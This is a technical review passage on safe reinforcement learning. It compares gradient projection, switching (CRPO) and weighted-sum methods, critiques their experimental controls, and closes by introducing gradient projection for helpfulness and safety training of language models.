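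*Safe and Balanced* also handles several rewards and costs but combines only the rewards. Its algorithm, CR-MOPO, uses a natural-gradient version of CAGrad while all the limits hold. When any costs exceed their limits, it picks any one of those costs and takes a step to lower it alone, as CRPO does. In the example with $g_1$ and $g_2$, it would have the same problem, because repairing one violation would enlarge the other.

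For policies with a separate parameter for each state and action, the paper proves that both the distance from a best trade-off and the excess cost shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. As with CRPO, the result applies to a policy drawn at random from those the algorithm classified as safe. The proof is evidence that handling one violated constraint at a time can work eventually, but it doesn't show that this is efficient when the constraints conflict.

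A variant called CR-MOPO-Soft treats the safety constraint as one more objective in the combination. The reasoning is that a policy well inside the cost limit can improve its reward without constantly exceeding the limit. On a simulated running task with a very low cost limit, both CR-MOPO and the soft variant had better reward and safety than CRPO run on the sum of the rewards.

The comparison with LP3, an earlier DeepMind method that adjusts a weight for each constraint, is less one-sided than the paper suggests. On a walking task, CR-MOPO earned more than 800 for moving and more than 600 for height, while LP3 earned about 250 for moving and about 800 for height. Which result is better depends on how much the user values each reward.

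## Comparing projection with switching in experiments

Gu and colleagues ran the most direct test of projection against switching, comparing PCRPO with CRPO on two tasks from Safety-MuJoCo, the robot benchmark they built. In SafetyWalker, a two-legged robot earns reward for walking fast. In SafetyHumanoidStandup, a humanoid earns reward for raising itself off the ground. They report that PCRPO did better than CRPO on both reward and safety in both tasks. They show training curves but no table of final values, and they don't state how many runs the curves average.

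### What the test against CRPO measured

The safety cost in these two tasks mostly measures effort. The walker's cost is a weighted sum of its squared motor commands, and the humanoid's cost adds a term for the forces on its body. The penalties for falling or leaving a healthy posture belong to other tasks in the benchmark. Because these costs accumulate at every time step, a batch of 16,000 steps should give a much better estimate of the safety gradient than it would if the cost came from rare collisions.

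Training ignored safety for the first 640,000 steps (40 of the 500 updates), so the compared methods may start from policies far over the limit. The comparison therefore tests how well each method recovers as much as how well it stays safe.

The delay also affects how to read the 178 reward updates and 322 safety updates that Gu and colleagues counted for CRPO on the standing-up task. If the first 40 reward updates were compulsory, CRPO chose reward in only 138 of the remaining 460, or 30 per cent. Without the order of the updates, we cannot tell whether CRPO switched back and forth constantly or went through one long recovery followed by steady progress.

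The step sizes also cast doubt on the comparison. The Safety-MuJoCo settings include a KL bound of 0.05 for cost updates, while Gu and colleagues give 0.01 for reward updates in most versions of PCRPO. The length of a trust-region step grows with the square root of the bound, so if CRPO used the same two bounds, its safety steps were about 2.2 times as long as its reward steps. Each correction could then have overshot the limit and given up reward unnecessarily, and the lost reward would look like a weakness of switching.

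### The slack and projection ablations

Gu and colleagues tried four slack settings on SafetyWalker and report that all of them balanced reward and safety better than CRPO. One setting has no upper edge, so it never takes a pure safety step. Another keeps a fixed band, and the other two shrink their bands during training until the algorithm is close to CRPO. It is a little surprising that such different settings all did better. Perhaps blending helps most during the early recovery, when all four have wide bands. Or perhaps the CRPO run had a problem, such as badly chosen step sizes, that affected every comparison.

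The other ablation controlled for slack by using the same band for PCRPO and SCRPO, and PCRPO did better. But SCRPO also projects gradients, so the result can't show whether projection is better than no projection.

The experiments don't include a run of PCRPO with the same band but a plain average of the two gradients instead of projection. Symmetric projection and plain averaging give the same trust-region step when the gradients have equal length, so without this run the experiments cannot rule out that PCRPO's advantage over CRPO comes entirely from blending.

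### ESPO's savings and how often it projected

Gu and colleagues compared ESPO with CRPO and PCRPO on three Safety-MuJoCo tasks, using at least three random seeds. ESPO earned more reward than both on a reaching task, and the researchers report similar findings for walking. On the standing-up task, ESPO beat CRPO and roughly matched PCRPO. They also compared ESPO with three other methods on two velocity tasks.

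Every method ran for 500 updates, so ESPO used fewer samples only because its batches were smaller. ESPO uses its larger batch size only after a projected update, so we can estimate the number of projected updates from its sample totals. On the reaching task, it used about 5.7 million steps. If all 500 batches had been the smaller size of 11,200 steps, the total would have been 5.6 million. The extra 0.1 million steps are enough to enlarge about 16 batches to 17,600 steps, which suggests about 16 projected updates.

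| Task | ESPO's samples | Other methods' samples | Saving | Implied projected updates, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 5.7 million | 8 million | 29% | 16 |
| Walking | 6.2 million | 8 million | 22.5% | 275 |
| Standing up | 5.1 million | 8 million | 36% | 138 |
| Hopper velocity | 7.3 million | 10 million | 27% | 130 |
| Ant velocity | 7.6 million | 10 million | 24% | 160 |

The last column assumes that ESPO applied its published batch rule from the first update. Each figure could be off by up to about eight because of rounding. If ESPO used full batches while training on reward alone, the first three figures would be lower. The paper's headline saving of 25 to 29 per cent matches the averages for the two benchmarks, but savings on individual tasks range from 22.5 to 36 per cent.

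On the reaching task, ESPO used projection in at most about 3 per cent of updates, so projection can hardly explain why it did better than CRPO. With the settings used there, ESPO blends the reward and cost gradients whenever the cost is under the limit. Nearly all of those blends were weighted sums of gradients that did not conflict. The gain probably came from blending, unless the smaller batches or chance produced it.

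The walking task had many more projected updates. ESPO blends there only when the cost is at or above the limit, so its estimated cost must have been at or above the limit for about half of training. This is expected of any policy that hovers at its limit, but it means that a claim of "ensuring safety" on this task can refer only to the average cost or the final policy.

Another test on the walking task varied the batch sizes. Raising the larger size from 16,000 to 19,200 steps increased the reward and lengthened training from 58 to 67 minutes, compared with 71 minutes for CRPO. More data during conflict evidently helped, but the test didn't include CRPO with more data, or ESPO with the same intermediate batch size for every update.

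### PCRPO on the velocity tasks

Gu and colleagues also tested PCRPO on velocity tasks from OmniSafe, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms. The cost in these tasks is the number of steps above a speed threshold. They compared PCRPO with PCPO, which projects the policy; PPO-Lagrangian, which uses a multiplier; and CUP, which improves the policy and then projects it back towards the constraint. Each run lasted 10 million steps.

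On the Hopper task, which uses a one-legged robot, PCRPO earned the most reward and stayed safe, while CUP and PPO-Lagrangian struggled to meet the safety limit. On the Ant task, which uses a four-legged robot, PCRPO earned comparable reward and stayed fully safe. CUP and PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit, and PCPO met it but earned less reward.

PCRPO's slack gives it an advantage on the Hopper task, where the band ran from 16 up to the cost limit of 25. Blending under conflict tends to push the cost towards the lower edge, so PCRPO's effective target was probably well below 25, while PPO-Lagrangian's was 25. It would be fairer to compare their rewards with PPO-Lagrangian's target also set below 25.

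On the Ant task, the limit was 0.5, which allows one step above the speed threshold in every two episodes. One extra step per episode would be trivial at a limit of 25, but here it breaks the constraint.

The learning rates differed too. PCRPO and PCPO used 0.001, and CUP and PPO-Lagrangian used 0.0003. Gu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiments with a rate of 0.001 for every method, without gradually reducing it. CUP and PPO-Lagrangian then performed poorly, and PCRPO performed far better.

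Using equal settings in this rerun doesn't make the comparison fair. The learning rate controls how fast the policy changes in PPO-style methods, but in TRPO-style methods the KL bound controls this, and the learning rate usually affects only the critics. Setting every rate to 0.001 would therefore more than triple the policy's learning rate in CUP and PPO-Lagrangian without changing PCRPO's policy steps. The original comparison, which uses OmniSafe's tuned settings for the other methods, is more informative.

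PCPO is the best-matched baseline, since it shares PCRPO's learning rate, KL bound and batch size. PCRPO's higher reward on both tasks is reasonable evidence that it can outperform projecting the policy. These experiments didn't include CRPO, so they don't show how PCRPO compares with switching, and one can't combine them with the Safety-MuJoCo results to rank all the methods. In the ESPO paper, Gu and colleagues cite earlier work in which PCPO, CUP and PPO-Lagrangian generally performed better than CRPO, so CRPO may be easier to beat.

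### Where KFCPO's 10.3 to 50.2 per cent comes from

Lim and Yoo report that KFCPO earned 10.3 to 50.2 per cent more reward than the best method that respected the cost limit. They used four tasks from Safety Gymnasium, in which a simple point robot or a car drives to goals or presses buttons while avoiding hazards. They trained each method for 1 million steps with three random seeds and averaged the last ten rounds of training to get the final figures.

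The two percentages come from the two goal tasks. With the point robot, KFCPO earned 50.2 per cent more reward than TRPO-Lagrangian, at an average safety cost of 21.46. With the car, it earned 10.3 per cent more than CUP, at a cost of 16.07 against CUP's 22.29. On the button tasks, all the methods earned little reward and only KFCPO met the cost limit, so there was no other safe method to compare it with.

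The headline figure depends heavily on leaving out every method over the cost limit. CPO earned the highest reward on the point robot's goal task, but its cost was 28.05, slightly over the limit (usually 25 in Safety Gymnasium). KFCPO uses a margin coefficient to target a cost below the limit. With a somewhat lower target, CPO might have met the limit and still earned more than TRPO-Lagrangian. Lim and Yoo also excluded P3O, which penalizes violations, because its learning was unstable, although it stayed within the limit on both goal tasks.

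The paper has no ablation, so the gain could come from any of KFCPO's components:

- the K-FAC optimiser
- the weights that depend on the cost
- projection of the safety gradient
- a KL bound of 0.005, tighter than the usual 0.01 to 0.02, with cancellation of any update that exceeds it
- many small policy updates on each batch, where CPO makes one

The number of updates per batch is a particular concern because training lasted only 1 million steps. A method that learns more from each batch has an advantage in such a short run, and that advantage might disappear in longer training. Lim and Yoo attribute CPO's and PCPO's violations partly to errors in the usual approximation of the natural gradient, which K-FAC replaces. If they are right, some of KFCPO's gain comes from K-FAC rather than from combining gradients. Running KFCPO with projection turned off would be an easy first check. The experiments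 also did not include CRPO or PCRPO, although Lim and Yoo present KFCPO as an improvement on PCRPO.

### Independent runs of CRPO

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) independently tested CRPO alongside six other safe methods on eight simulated robot tasks at three levels of difficulty. Every run lasted 500 million steps with a cost limit of 25, and the results are averaged over ten seeds. The test did not include PCRPO.

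CRPO had the highest reward of any safe method in 3 of the 24 combinations of task and level, compared with 8 for P3O and 6 for FOCOPS, a trust-region method. PPO-Lagrangian had the highest reward in only 2 but met the cost limit in 23. The table gives reward, then cost, for a selection of tasks.

| Task and level | CRPO | PPO-Lagrangian | P3O | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reach goals, level 1 | 33.2 / 24.8 | 34.3 / 24.9 | 33.6 / 25.2 | 37.2 / 25.1 |
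| Point robot, drive in a circle, level 1 | 114.5 / 24.7 | 89.9 / 25.3 | 96.7 / 29.0 | 88.7 / 32.5 |
| Robot arm, reach a target, level 2 | 186.9 / 23.0 | 66.6 / 24.9 | 139.3 / 24.7 | 177.5 / 24.6 |
| Point robot, push a block, level 1 | 17.3 / 25.0 | 26.6 / 17.6 | 47.7 / 26.7 | 64.3 / 24.4 |
| Humanoid, speed limit, level 1 | 2,824 / 29.0 | 2,443 / 12.0 | 1,626 / 19.3 | 228 / 3.1 |
| Walker, avoid hazards underfoot, level 1 | 1,147 / 7.3 | 8,974 / 16.6 | 9,137 / 16.2 | 877 / 6.2 |

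CRPO met the limit in 14 of the 24 combinations and exceeded it only slightly in seven others, where its cost was between 25.0 and 26.3. Small excesses are to be expected because CRPO ran with no tolerance, so its target was exactly the limit. The three clear violations, from 29.0 to 36.3, were all on the humanoid's speed-limit task. Switching thus controlled the average cost quite accurately on most tasks, but these final averages can't show whether the cost oscillated during training.

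The walker result is odd. Ordinary PPO, which ignores cost, earned 8,262 on this task at a cost of 15.0, which is under the limit of 25. CRPO should therefore have taken almost nothing but reward steps and matched PPO. One possible cause is the way the implementation measures cost. Tomilin and colleagues describe CRPO's tolerance as a per-step quantity, and their other methods compare the cost per step with the limit divided by the full episode length, here 25/2,000 = 0.0125. If CRPO does the same, a walker that falls after 200 steps with a total cost of 7 has a cost of 0.035 per step, so CRPO would take a safety step even though the episode's cost is far below the limit. The robot might then never get enough reward steps to learn to walk. A projection method with the same cost test would probably fail in the same way.

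The benchmark also includes a simple form of blending. PPOCost subtracts the cost from the reward, so it roughly follows the sum $g_r+g_s$ at every update, regardless of the current cost. It met the limit in half of the combinations. It reached a cost of 150.8 when pushing the block at level 1, and on the goal task at level 1 it ended with a cost of 10.2 and less reward than CRPO. These results suggest that blending needs a rule that takes the limit into account.

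*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) reports further runs of CRPO on three walking and hopping robots, with a cost limit of 0.1. On the Ant, CRPO performed the task much better than CPO. A version of CRPO that gives the agent a learned representation of safety earned a similar return on the Ant, with far fewer failures during training. A switching method can therefore become safer without changing how it combines gradients.

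When Fan and colleagues tested their boundary-seeking method, they included both CRPO and ESPO, but on only one task. PCRPO seems to have had little independent testing. One obstacle is that its code is not public, according to Wagner and colleagues.

The results for SB-TRPO provide some evidence about blending, since it mixes reward and safety steps without projecting them, while CPO takes pure safety steps whenever it can't meet the limit within one update. SB-TRPO earned much more reward than CPO, but not on Hopper Velocity, where the two were level, at 860 and 880, and both were safe in every episode. Avoiding pure safety steps can therefore help a great deal without projection, at least when the cost limit is zero.

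### Controls for a fair test

A test of whether projection improves on switching needs these controls:

- Switching with the same slack. CRPO should aim for the cost at which the projection method settles. Otherwise one method earns more reward simply because it accepts more cost, or looks safer because it aims lower.
- Blending without projection, inside the same band. The plain average should be one version and the normalised sum another, since the normalised sum also improves both objectives whenever they conflict.
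- Equal step length. Reward, safety and blended updates should all have the same KL bound in every method.
- Equal tuning. Each method should get the same number of trial settings. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered PPO's clipping range from 0.3 to 0.1, the rewards of three methods on the block-pushing task rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81. All three had been behind FOCOPS, which earned about 50, and all three overtook it.
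- Several training runs. In the same benchmark, the 95 per cent confidence interval extended on average 40 per cent either side of the mean with three seeds and 22 per cent with five. KFCPO's 10.3 per cent gain over CUP, from three seeds, could easily be chance if its tasks are similarly variable.
- Cost during training as well as at the end. A suitable measure is the average excess over the limit as a fraction of the limit, which Tomilin and colleagues call cumulative violation.

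With $T$ measurements of the cost during training, that measure is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\max(J_C(\theta_t)-d,\,0)}{d}.$$

Suppose the limit is 40 and the cost alternates between 30 and 50. The average cost equals the limit, but the measure is 0.125, compared with zero for a policy that stays at 40. Projection is supposed to make this difference, so the measure should be the main result of such a test. One has to calculate it for each run before averaging, because averaging the curves first can hide the oscillation.

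The measure can also reveal violations that don't appear in the final results. On the humanoid's speed-limit task, P3O finished within the limit, but its average excess over all of training was larger than the limit itself. Tomilin and colleagues report this measure for four methods, not including CRPO.

The table shows which controls the published comparisons include.

| Comparison | Switching with same slack | Blending without projection | Equal step length | Equal tuning | Training runs | Cost during training |
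|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCRPO and CRPO | Not stated | No | Doubtful | Not stated | Not stated | Curves |
| PCRPO and PCPO, CUP, PPO-Lagrangian | No switching method | No | Same KL bound for PCPO and CUP | Library settings, then one learning rate for all | Not stated | Curves |
| ESPO and CRPO, PCRPO | Not stated | No | Doubtful | Not stated | At least 3 | Curves |
| KFCPO and six methods | No switching method | No | No | Library settings for the other methods | 3 | Curves |
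| SB-TRPO and ten methods | No CRPO, same zero limit for all | Yes | Equal reward and safety steps within SB-TRPO | Library settings, one $\beta$ for all tasks | 5 | Last 50 episodes |
| CRPO in CRAX | CRPO without slack, no projection method | PPOCost, without a band | Mostly shared PPO settings | Shared settings tuned for four methods, not CRPO | 10 | Curves, full measure for four methods |

None of these comparisons tests the same slack band with and without projection, which is the simplest way to isolate the effect of projection. Four versions of one algorithm would be enough: CRPO with a matched target, and three with a slack band that use the plain average, the normalised sum or symmetric projection inside it. The limit should restrict the policy in every task, which rules out the easiest level of two CRAX tasks.

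Such a test now takes little compute. Tomilin and colleagues completed their whole evaluation of eight methods on eight tasks, with three levels and ten seeds, in two weeks on a single graphics processor. That was 1,920 runs. Testing four versions on eight tasks with ten seeds would take 320 runs, or roughly three days allowing for the extra gradient calculations.

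## How often conflict occurs and whether removing it helps

Projection changes an update only when the reward and safety gradients conflict, so the choice of projection rule matters little if conflicts are rare or do little harm. Papers on safe reinforcement learning seldom report how often they detect conflicts. Li and colleagues do report this for COX-Q, which checks for conflicts between gradients with respect to actions during data collection.

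### What COX-Q counts as a conflict

COX-Q tests for conflict only in states where the expected cost exceeds the limit. It counts a conflict if shifting the average action along $g_r+\lambda g_s$, where $\lambda$ is the current Lagrange multiplier, would lower the estimated reward or raise the estimated cost. Both gradients come from optimistic estimates, which are high for reward and low for cost.

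COX-Q doesn't always count gradients more than 90 degrees apart as conflicting. With equal action variances, $g_r=(1,0)$ and $g_s=(-4,3)$ are 143 degrees apart, but a multiplier of 0.2 gives a direction that improves both objectives, so COX-Q would record no conflict. It would record one with a multiplier of 0.1 or 1. The conflict rate depends on the multiplier as well as the angle.

### Few conflicts in safe navigation

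Li and colleagues measured how often the gradients conflicted on five navigation tasks, in which a simple point robot or a car reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes an object while avoiding hazards. The cost limit was 10 per episode. Over the first 200,000 steps, conflicts occurred less than 10 per cent of the time. On PointPush1, where the point robot pushes an object to a goal, the rate was below 2 per cent.

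Resolving the conflicts brought little benefit in an ablation on some of these tasks. The ablation compared COX-Q with two variants that used the same critics, which predict a range of possible outcomes instead of a single average. One variant had no optimistic exploration. The other explored like ORAC, a 2025 method that seeks high reward and low cost but doesn't enforce the cost limit during data collection. All three performed about equally well in navigation.

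Biased cost estimates were the larger problem. Early in training, the critics underestimated costs, and the policies exceeded the cost limit both while collecting data and in tests. Li and colleagues conclude that this underestimation, rather than the exploration method, is the main bottleneck when costs are sparse. They suggest replaying the most informative experience more often to improve the cost critic.

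On tasks with a speed limit, the exploration method did matter. Both kinds of optimistic exploration raised the safety cost during data collection, but COX-Q kept it within the cost limit. This advantage may not come from resolving conflicts, because COX-Q also shortens or cancels a shift that would take the estimated cost over the limit. The ablation doesn't separate the two mechanisms, and Li and colleagues give no conflict rates for the speed tasks.

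### Why the rate was low

Li and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that conflicts often arise between objectives of very different sizes, whereas reward and cost in these tasks both range from about 0 to 30. The second is that reward and cost are both concentrated in rare events, so most exploration gradients are close to zero and their directions are highly random.

The gradients' scale doesn't affect an ordinary conflict test, but it does affect COX-Q's, where the longer gradient can dominate the sum. But in navigation the multiplier started at 0.001, so the reward gradient would have dominated at first even if both gradients had been equally long.

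Sparsity explains the small number of dangerous states more convincingly than it explains random gradients. Two gradients with independent random directions conflict half the time. With a very small multiplier, COX-Q's test would detect nearly all of those conflicts, so pure noise should produce a conflict rate near 50 per cent in the states COX-Q tests.

A more likely cause is that COX-Q didn't test most states for conflict. It converts the limit of 10 per 400-step episode into a limit on discounted cost, which is 1.0 at the discount factor of 0.975. It tests a state only if the critic predicts a discounted cost above 1.0, which mostly reflects the next 40 steps or so. States far from any hazard should fall below that limit. A critic that underestimates cost would also leave some dangerous states untested, so the bias that Li and colleagues identified may have lowered the measured conflict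 rate. If the rate is a share of all steps, a low value doesn't show that reward and safety agree near a hazard.

### Driving with a near-zero limit

Li and colleagues also tested COX-Q in a driving simulator with a cost limit of 0.01. They chose this limit to make conflicts more frequent by keeping the policy in the unsafe region during training. The car had to overtake a slow vehicle on a two-lane highway, or turn left across traffic at an intersection or a T-junction without traffic lights. They trained each method for 512,000 steps and then tested it on 2,000 episodes per scenario. An episode timed out if the car did not reach its goal within 60 seconds.

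The comparison included four other methods. CPPOPID and SACLag both use Lagrange multipliers, but only SACLag can reuse old experience. CAL adds cautious cost estimates and a stronger penalty for violations. The version of ORAC in this test used the same kind of critics as COX-Q. Unsafe training events are collisions and departures from the road during data collection.

| Scenario | Measure | CPPOPID | SACLag | CAL | ORAC | COX-Q |
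|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | Test collisions | 331 | 194 | 186 | 97 | 99 |
| | Test timeouts | 0 | 2 | 1 | 887 | 0 |
| | Unsafe training events | 3,697 | 1,570 | 1,544 | 3,215 | 1,665 |
| Intersection | Test collisions | 183 | 33 | 23 | 18 | 12 |
| | Test timeouts | 0 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| | Unsafe training events | 4,969 | 1,755 | 739 | 3,589 | 1,123 |
| T-junction | Test collisions | 195 | 55 | 36 | 28 | 21 |
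| | Test timeouts | 0 | 0 | 17 | 86 | 5 |
| | Unsafe training events | 5,513 | 1,965 | 1,675 | 3,837 | 1,794 |

COX-Q had the fewest test collisions at the intersection and the T-junction. ORAC had two fewer than COX-Q when overtaking, but it timed out in 44 per cent of those episodes, and a car that stays behind the slow vehicle has less opportunity to crash. Among overtaking episodes that did not time out, ORAC collided in 8.7 per cent and COX-Q in 5.0 per cent.

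During training, CAL had fewer unsafe events than COX-Q in all three scenarios, and SACLag had fewer when overtaking. This is probably because neither CAL nor SACLag adds optimistic exploration. If every crash during training is expensive, CAL might be the better choice even though it had more collisions in testing.

The comparison with ORAC is the most relevant to gradient conflict. COX-Q had 48 to 69 per cent fewer unsafe training events than ORAC and almost no timeouts, which Li and colleagues attribute to resolving the conflicts. However, COX-Q also cancels any shift that would raise the expected cost once the cost is over the limit, as it nearly always was in this test. That rule alone might account for much of the reduction.

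Li and colleagues trained each method only once per scenario, with the same random seed, because training took so long. At the two junctions, COX-Q and ORAC differed by six and seven collisions. Differences that small could be chance even with fixed policies, and another training run could have changed them further. The 887 timeouts certainly reflect how that ORAC policy behaves, but another seed might have produced a policy that overtakes.

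### Other measurements of conflict

Judging by Gu and colleagues' sample totals, ESPO used projection in roughly 3 to 55 per cent of updates, depending on the task. That range excludes any conflict outside the slack band, where ESPO follows only one gradient. Wagner and colleagues measured the angle between SB-TRPO's updates and each gradient, which limits the angle between the two gradients but doesn't determine it. If an update is 70 degrees from one gradient and 75 from the other, the gradients can be up to 145 degrees apart, so they may either conflict or agree.

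In theory, the two gradients are exactly opposed at a constrained optimum where the safety limit is binding, so the true angle between them should approach 180 degrees by the end of successful training, although noise can hide this. COX-Q's test detects this poorly because the combined direction it checks is close to zero there. A conflict rate from the first 200,000 steps is also weak evidence about this later stage. A plot of the reward–safety cosine over complete training runs, with an estimate of the noise, would be much more informative, but nobody seems to have published one.

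Measurements from other fields show how much the rate varies with the problem:

- *CORD* (2026) trains a language-model agent by reinforcement learning and by imitation of another model. The two gradients had a negative cosine in 1,322 of 2,741 recorded batches, or 48.2 per cent. This is close to the half that unrelated gradients would give, so the size of the cosines matters more than the count.
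- *TRINITY* (2026), on finding highlights in videos, reports negative cosines early in training that then settled near zero. Aligned-MTL, a method for removing conflict, reduced the early fluctuations but left the final cosines unchanged.
- *PiKE* (2025) reports that conflicts are common in vision tasks and small language models but rare in large-scale language-model training. It counts a conflict only when one task's gradient opposes the gradient of the total loss, which is a stricter condition than a negative cosine between two tasks.

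Joint training can also hurt performance without much gradient conflict. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) tracked cosines between task gradients over 200 epochs and five seeds and found values near zero or slightly negative. Yet the share of variation in hardness that the model explained fell from 0.83 to 0.67 as the data for another property, resistivity, grew from 1,000 to 52,388 samples. An imbalance in the data seems a better explanation than opposed gradients, and projection wouldn't correct it.

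### The case for weighted sums

In 2022, two groups challenged the claim that gradient surgery improves multi-task learning. Both compared it with ordinary training on a weighted sum of the losses.

In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) compared a plain sum of the losses, each with a weight of 1, against PCGrad, MGDA and several related methods. The tasks involved overlapping digits, 40 attributes of celebrity faces, and street scenes. For the faces and street scenes, they tuned the strength of regularization, which discourages overfitting, separately for each method. No method consistently beat the plain sum, and the confidence intervals overlapped heavily. On the face dataset, PCGrad took about 35 times as long per epoch as the plain sum.

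The same paper includes reinforcement learning on Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks on which earlier papers had found PCGrad better than the plain sum. Kurin and colleagues stabilised training with standard techniques: a larger store of past experience, a penalty on large policy weights, and rewards normalised when each batch is drawn. The plain sum then did about as well as PCGrad on ten tasks. On 50 tasks, PCGrad's average was slightly but not significantly higher, and it took more than a week, compared with 15 hours for the plain sum. Kurin and colleagues believe the plain sum looked weak in Yu and colleagues' original test because the rewards were not normalised.

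Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, varied the weights instead of fixing them at 1. In their main experiments, they trained each model to translate English into two languages. For each pair of target languages, they trained 54 models on weighted sums of the two losses, one for each combination of nine sets of weights and six learning rates, and plotted the best trade-offs between the losses. The results of PCGrad, MGDA and the other methods fell on the same curve as those of the weighted sums. In most runs, the weights these methods computed hardly changed during training, so the methods behaved much like a fixed weighted sum.

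French and Romanian were an exception to the pattern of trade-offs. Romanian had far less training data, and weights of about 0.3 for Romanian and 0.7 for French gave both languages their best test results. The surgery methods stayed close to equal weights and did worse.

Xin and colleagues also show that a poorly tuned baseline can make a method look like an improvement. They simulated studies that each try only three learning rates. The best result varied six to seven times as much with the choice of those three rates as with the random seed. Repeating a badly tuned run with more seeds would therefore give false confidence. On the face dataset, five earlier papers reported average errors for MGDA ranging from 8.25 to 10.82 per cent.

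The two groups disagree about weights. Kurin and colleagues found that equal weights were sufficient with enough regularization. Xin and colleagues found that most of the best models on the street scenes, where one loss was about ten times the other, gave the larger loss a weight below 0.2. Xin and colleagues leave the question open for reinforcement learning. Kurin and colleagues partly answer it, but only for several rewards without a cost limit.

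### Replies and newer tests

*Gradient Deconfliction via Orthogonal Projections onto Subspaces For Multi-task Learning* (2025) is a direct reply. Its method, GradOPS, modifies the gradients so that none opposes any task's original gradient, then reweights them. Similar reweighting of the original gradients or of PCGrad's gradients gave lower average accuracy than GradOPS on three classification tasks. This comparison is a useful control because it separates the effect of removing conflict from the effect of changing the weights. It is less relevant to one reward and one cost, since PCGrad already gives the same guarantee for two gradients.

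*AutoScale* (2025) builds on the finding that weighted sums perform as well as more complex methods, or better, and tries to find good weights within a single training run. Other papers still compare a new method with untuned alternatives. For example, *The Double Dilemma in Multi-Task Radiology Report Generation* (2026) reports that its method outperforms seven multi-task optimisers, all run with their default settings. Given Xin and colleagues' findings, this is weak evidence that the new method is better.

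In the broadest recent test, *Exploring the Potential of Multi-objective Optimization for Single-task Model Learning*, Khosrowshahli, Park and colleagues (2026) compared fixed weighted sums with MGDA and other ways of combining gradients on four kinds of problem. They found both large gains and large losses.

One of the largest gains was unrelated to conflict. On a model that compresses and reconstructs images of faces, a version of MGDA that divides each gradient by its loss before combining them cut a standard measure of image error from 79.0 to 46.6. Its updates pointed in exactly the same direction as the weighted sum throughout training and differed only in size. Ordinary MGDA did change the direction, and its error was 296.

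For an image classifier trained on a simple sum of the losses, with 100 unevenly represented classes, balancing the classes raised accuracy from 38.96 to 42.46 per cent. The best gradient method added only a further 0.42 percentage points. UPGrad, a method that projects gradients to remove conflict, reduced another image model's error from 17.2 to 13.3 when there were five losses but raised it from 14.7 to 17.1 when there were three.

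The reinforcement learning result is the most favourable to combining gradients. A policy modified 1,000 molecules to try to meet three criteria for a possible drug. When separate reward gradients were combined, 54.1 per cent of the molecules met all three criteria, compared with 23.5 per cent when the policy used a single combined reward.

| Criterion | Single reward | Separate gradients |
|---|---|---|
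| Low enough tendency to dissolve in fat | 71.8% | 94.2% |
| Easy enough to synthesise | 77.9% | 72.6% |
| Strong enough binding to the target protein | 47.1% | 72.9% |
| All three | 23.5% | 54.1% |

The separate gradients did worse on ease of synthesis and better on the other two criteria. Different reward weights might have produced a similar shift. The method used here, Aligned-MTL, also evens out the strengths of the gradients, so the gain could come from better balance instead of less conflict. Khosrowshahli and colleagues did not search the weights exhaustively and say that their experiments don't establish an advantage over optimally tuned sums. They advise starting with a tuned weighted sum and don't consider a negative cosine enough reason to replace it.

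### What carries over to a cost limit

Xin and colleagues' weighted sums trace a curve of trade-offs, whereas a constrained problem asks for the point on that curve where the cost meets the limit. A fixed weight may be unable to select that point. Take the two policies from the earlier mixing example, one with reward 80 and cost 15 and the other with reward 100 and cost 65, and suppose that no policy does better than a random mixture of them. With a fixed weight $\lambda$ on cost, their scores are

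$$80-15\lambda\qquad\text{and}\qquad 100-65\lambda.$$

The two policies have equal scores at $\lambda=0.4$. The policy with a cost of 65 scores higher at any smaller weight, and the policy with a cost of 15 scores higher at any larger one. If the cost limit is 25, the best permitted mixture of the two has a reward of 84, but no fixed weight gives it a higher score than all the alternatives. At 0.4, every mixture scores 74.

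In many problems the cost changes more smoothly with the weight, and a search would find a suitable value. But testing each weight takes a separate training run, and runs with too little weight on cost produce unsafe policies. This may be acceptable in a simulator, but not on a real robot. The closest equivalent of a well-tuned weighted sum in safe reinforcement learning is therefore a Lagrange multiplier with a carefully chosen starting value and learning rate. A projection method should have to outperform both this baseline and CRPO.

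Kurin and colleagues' explanation for the benefits of gradient surgery applies less well to constrained problems. They argue that PCGrad and MGDA act partly as regularizers, because these methods can stop at points where the total loss could still fall. Stopping early can prevent overfitting to a fixed dataset. In a constrained problem, however, these stopping points include policies that exceed the safety-cost limit and policies that stay far below it.

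Their finding about tuning does apply here, and so does Xin and colleagues' observation that the weights barely moved. Every projected update has the form $g_r+\lambda g_s$, so researchers can plot $\lambda$ during training. If $\lambda$ stays almost constant, a fixed weight would probably work as well. If it changes a lot, the plot would show whether $\lambda$ responds to the cost or only to noise in the gradients.

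How much removing conflict helps also depends on how much reward is available near the cost limit. At a constrained optimum, the Lagrange multiplier is the extra reward that one more unit of cost allowance would bring. Wagner and colleagues raised the limit from 0 to 15 for the methods they compared with SB-TRPO. On the speed-limit tasks and Car Circle, the policies became much less safe but gained little reward. On harder tasks the gain was modest. These methods may have used the extra allowance badly. But if the allowance was worth so little, a better way of combining the gradients could recover only a little reward near the limit, even if the gradients conflicted at every update.

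## Projecting gradients when training language models

A language model is also a policy. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of one). Training the model to be useful and training it to be safe can change the same weights in different directions.

Language model training uses gradient projection in two settings. In the first, a developer uses reinforcement learning to raise a helpfulness reward while limiting a safety cost. This problem is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). In the second, a customer fine-tunes a model that already refuses harmful requests, and the provider wants the model to keep refusing them. The second setting has no cost limit, only a safety gradient that the update should not oppose.

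### Helpfulness rewards and safety costs

Safe RLHF (2023) trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then balances the two scores with a Lagrange multiplier. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the multiplier with GAPO, a variant of MGDA that divides each gradient by its length raised to a power $p$, then takes the shortest weighted average of the results.

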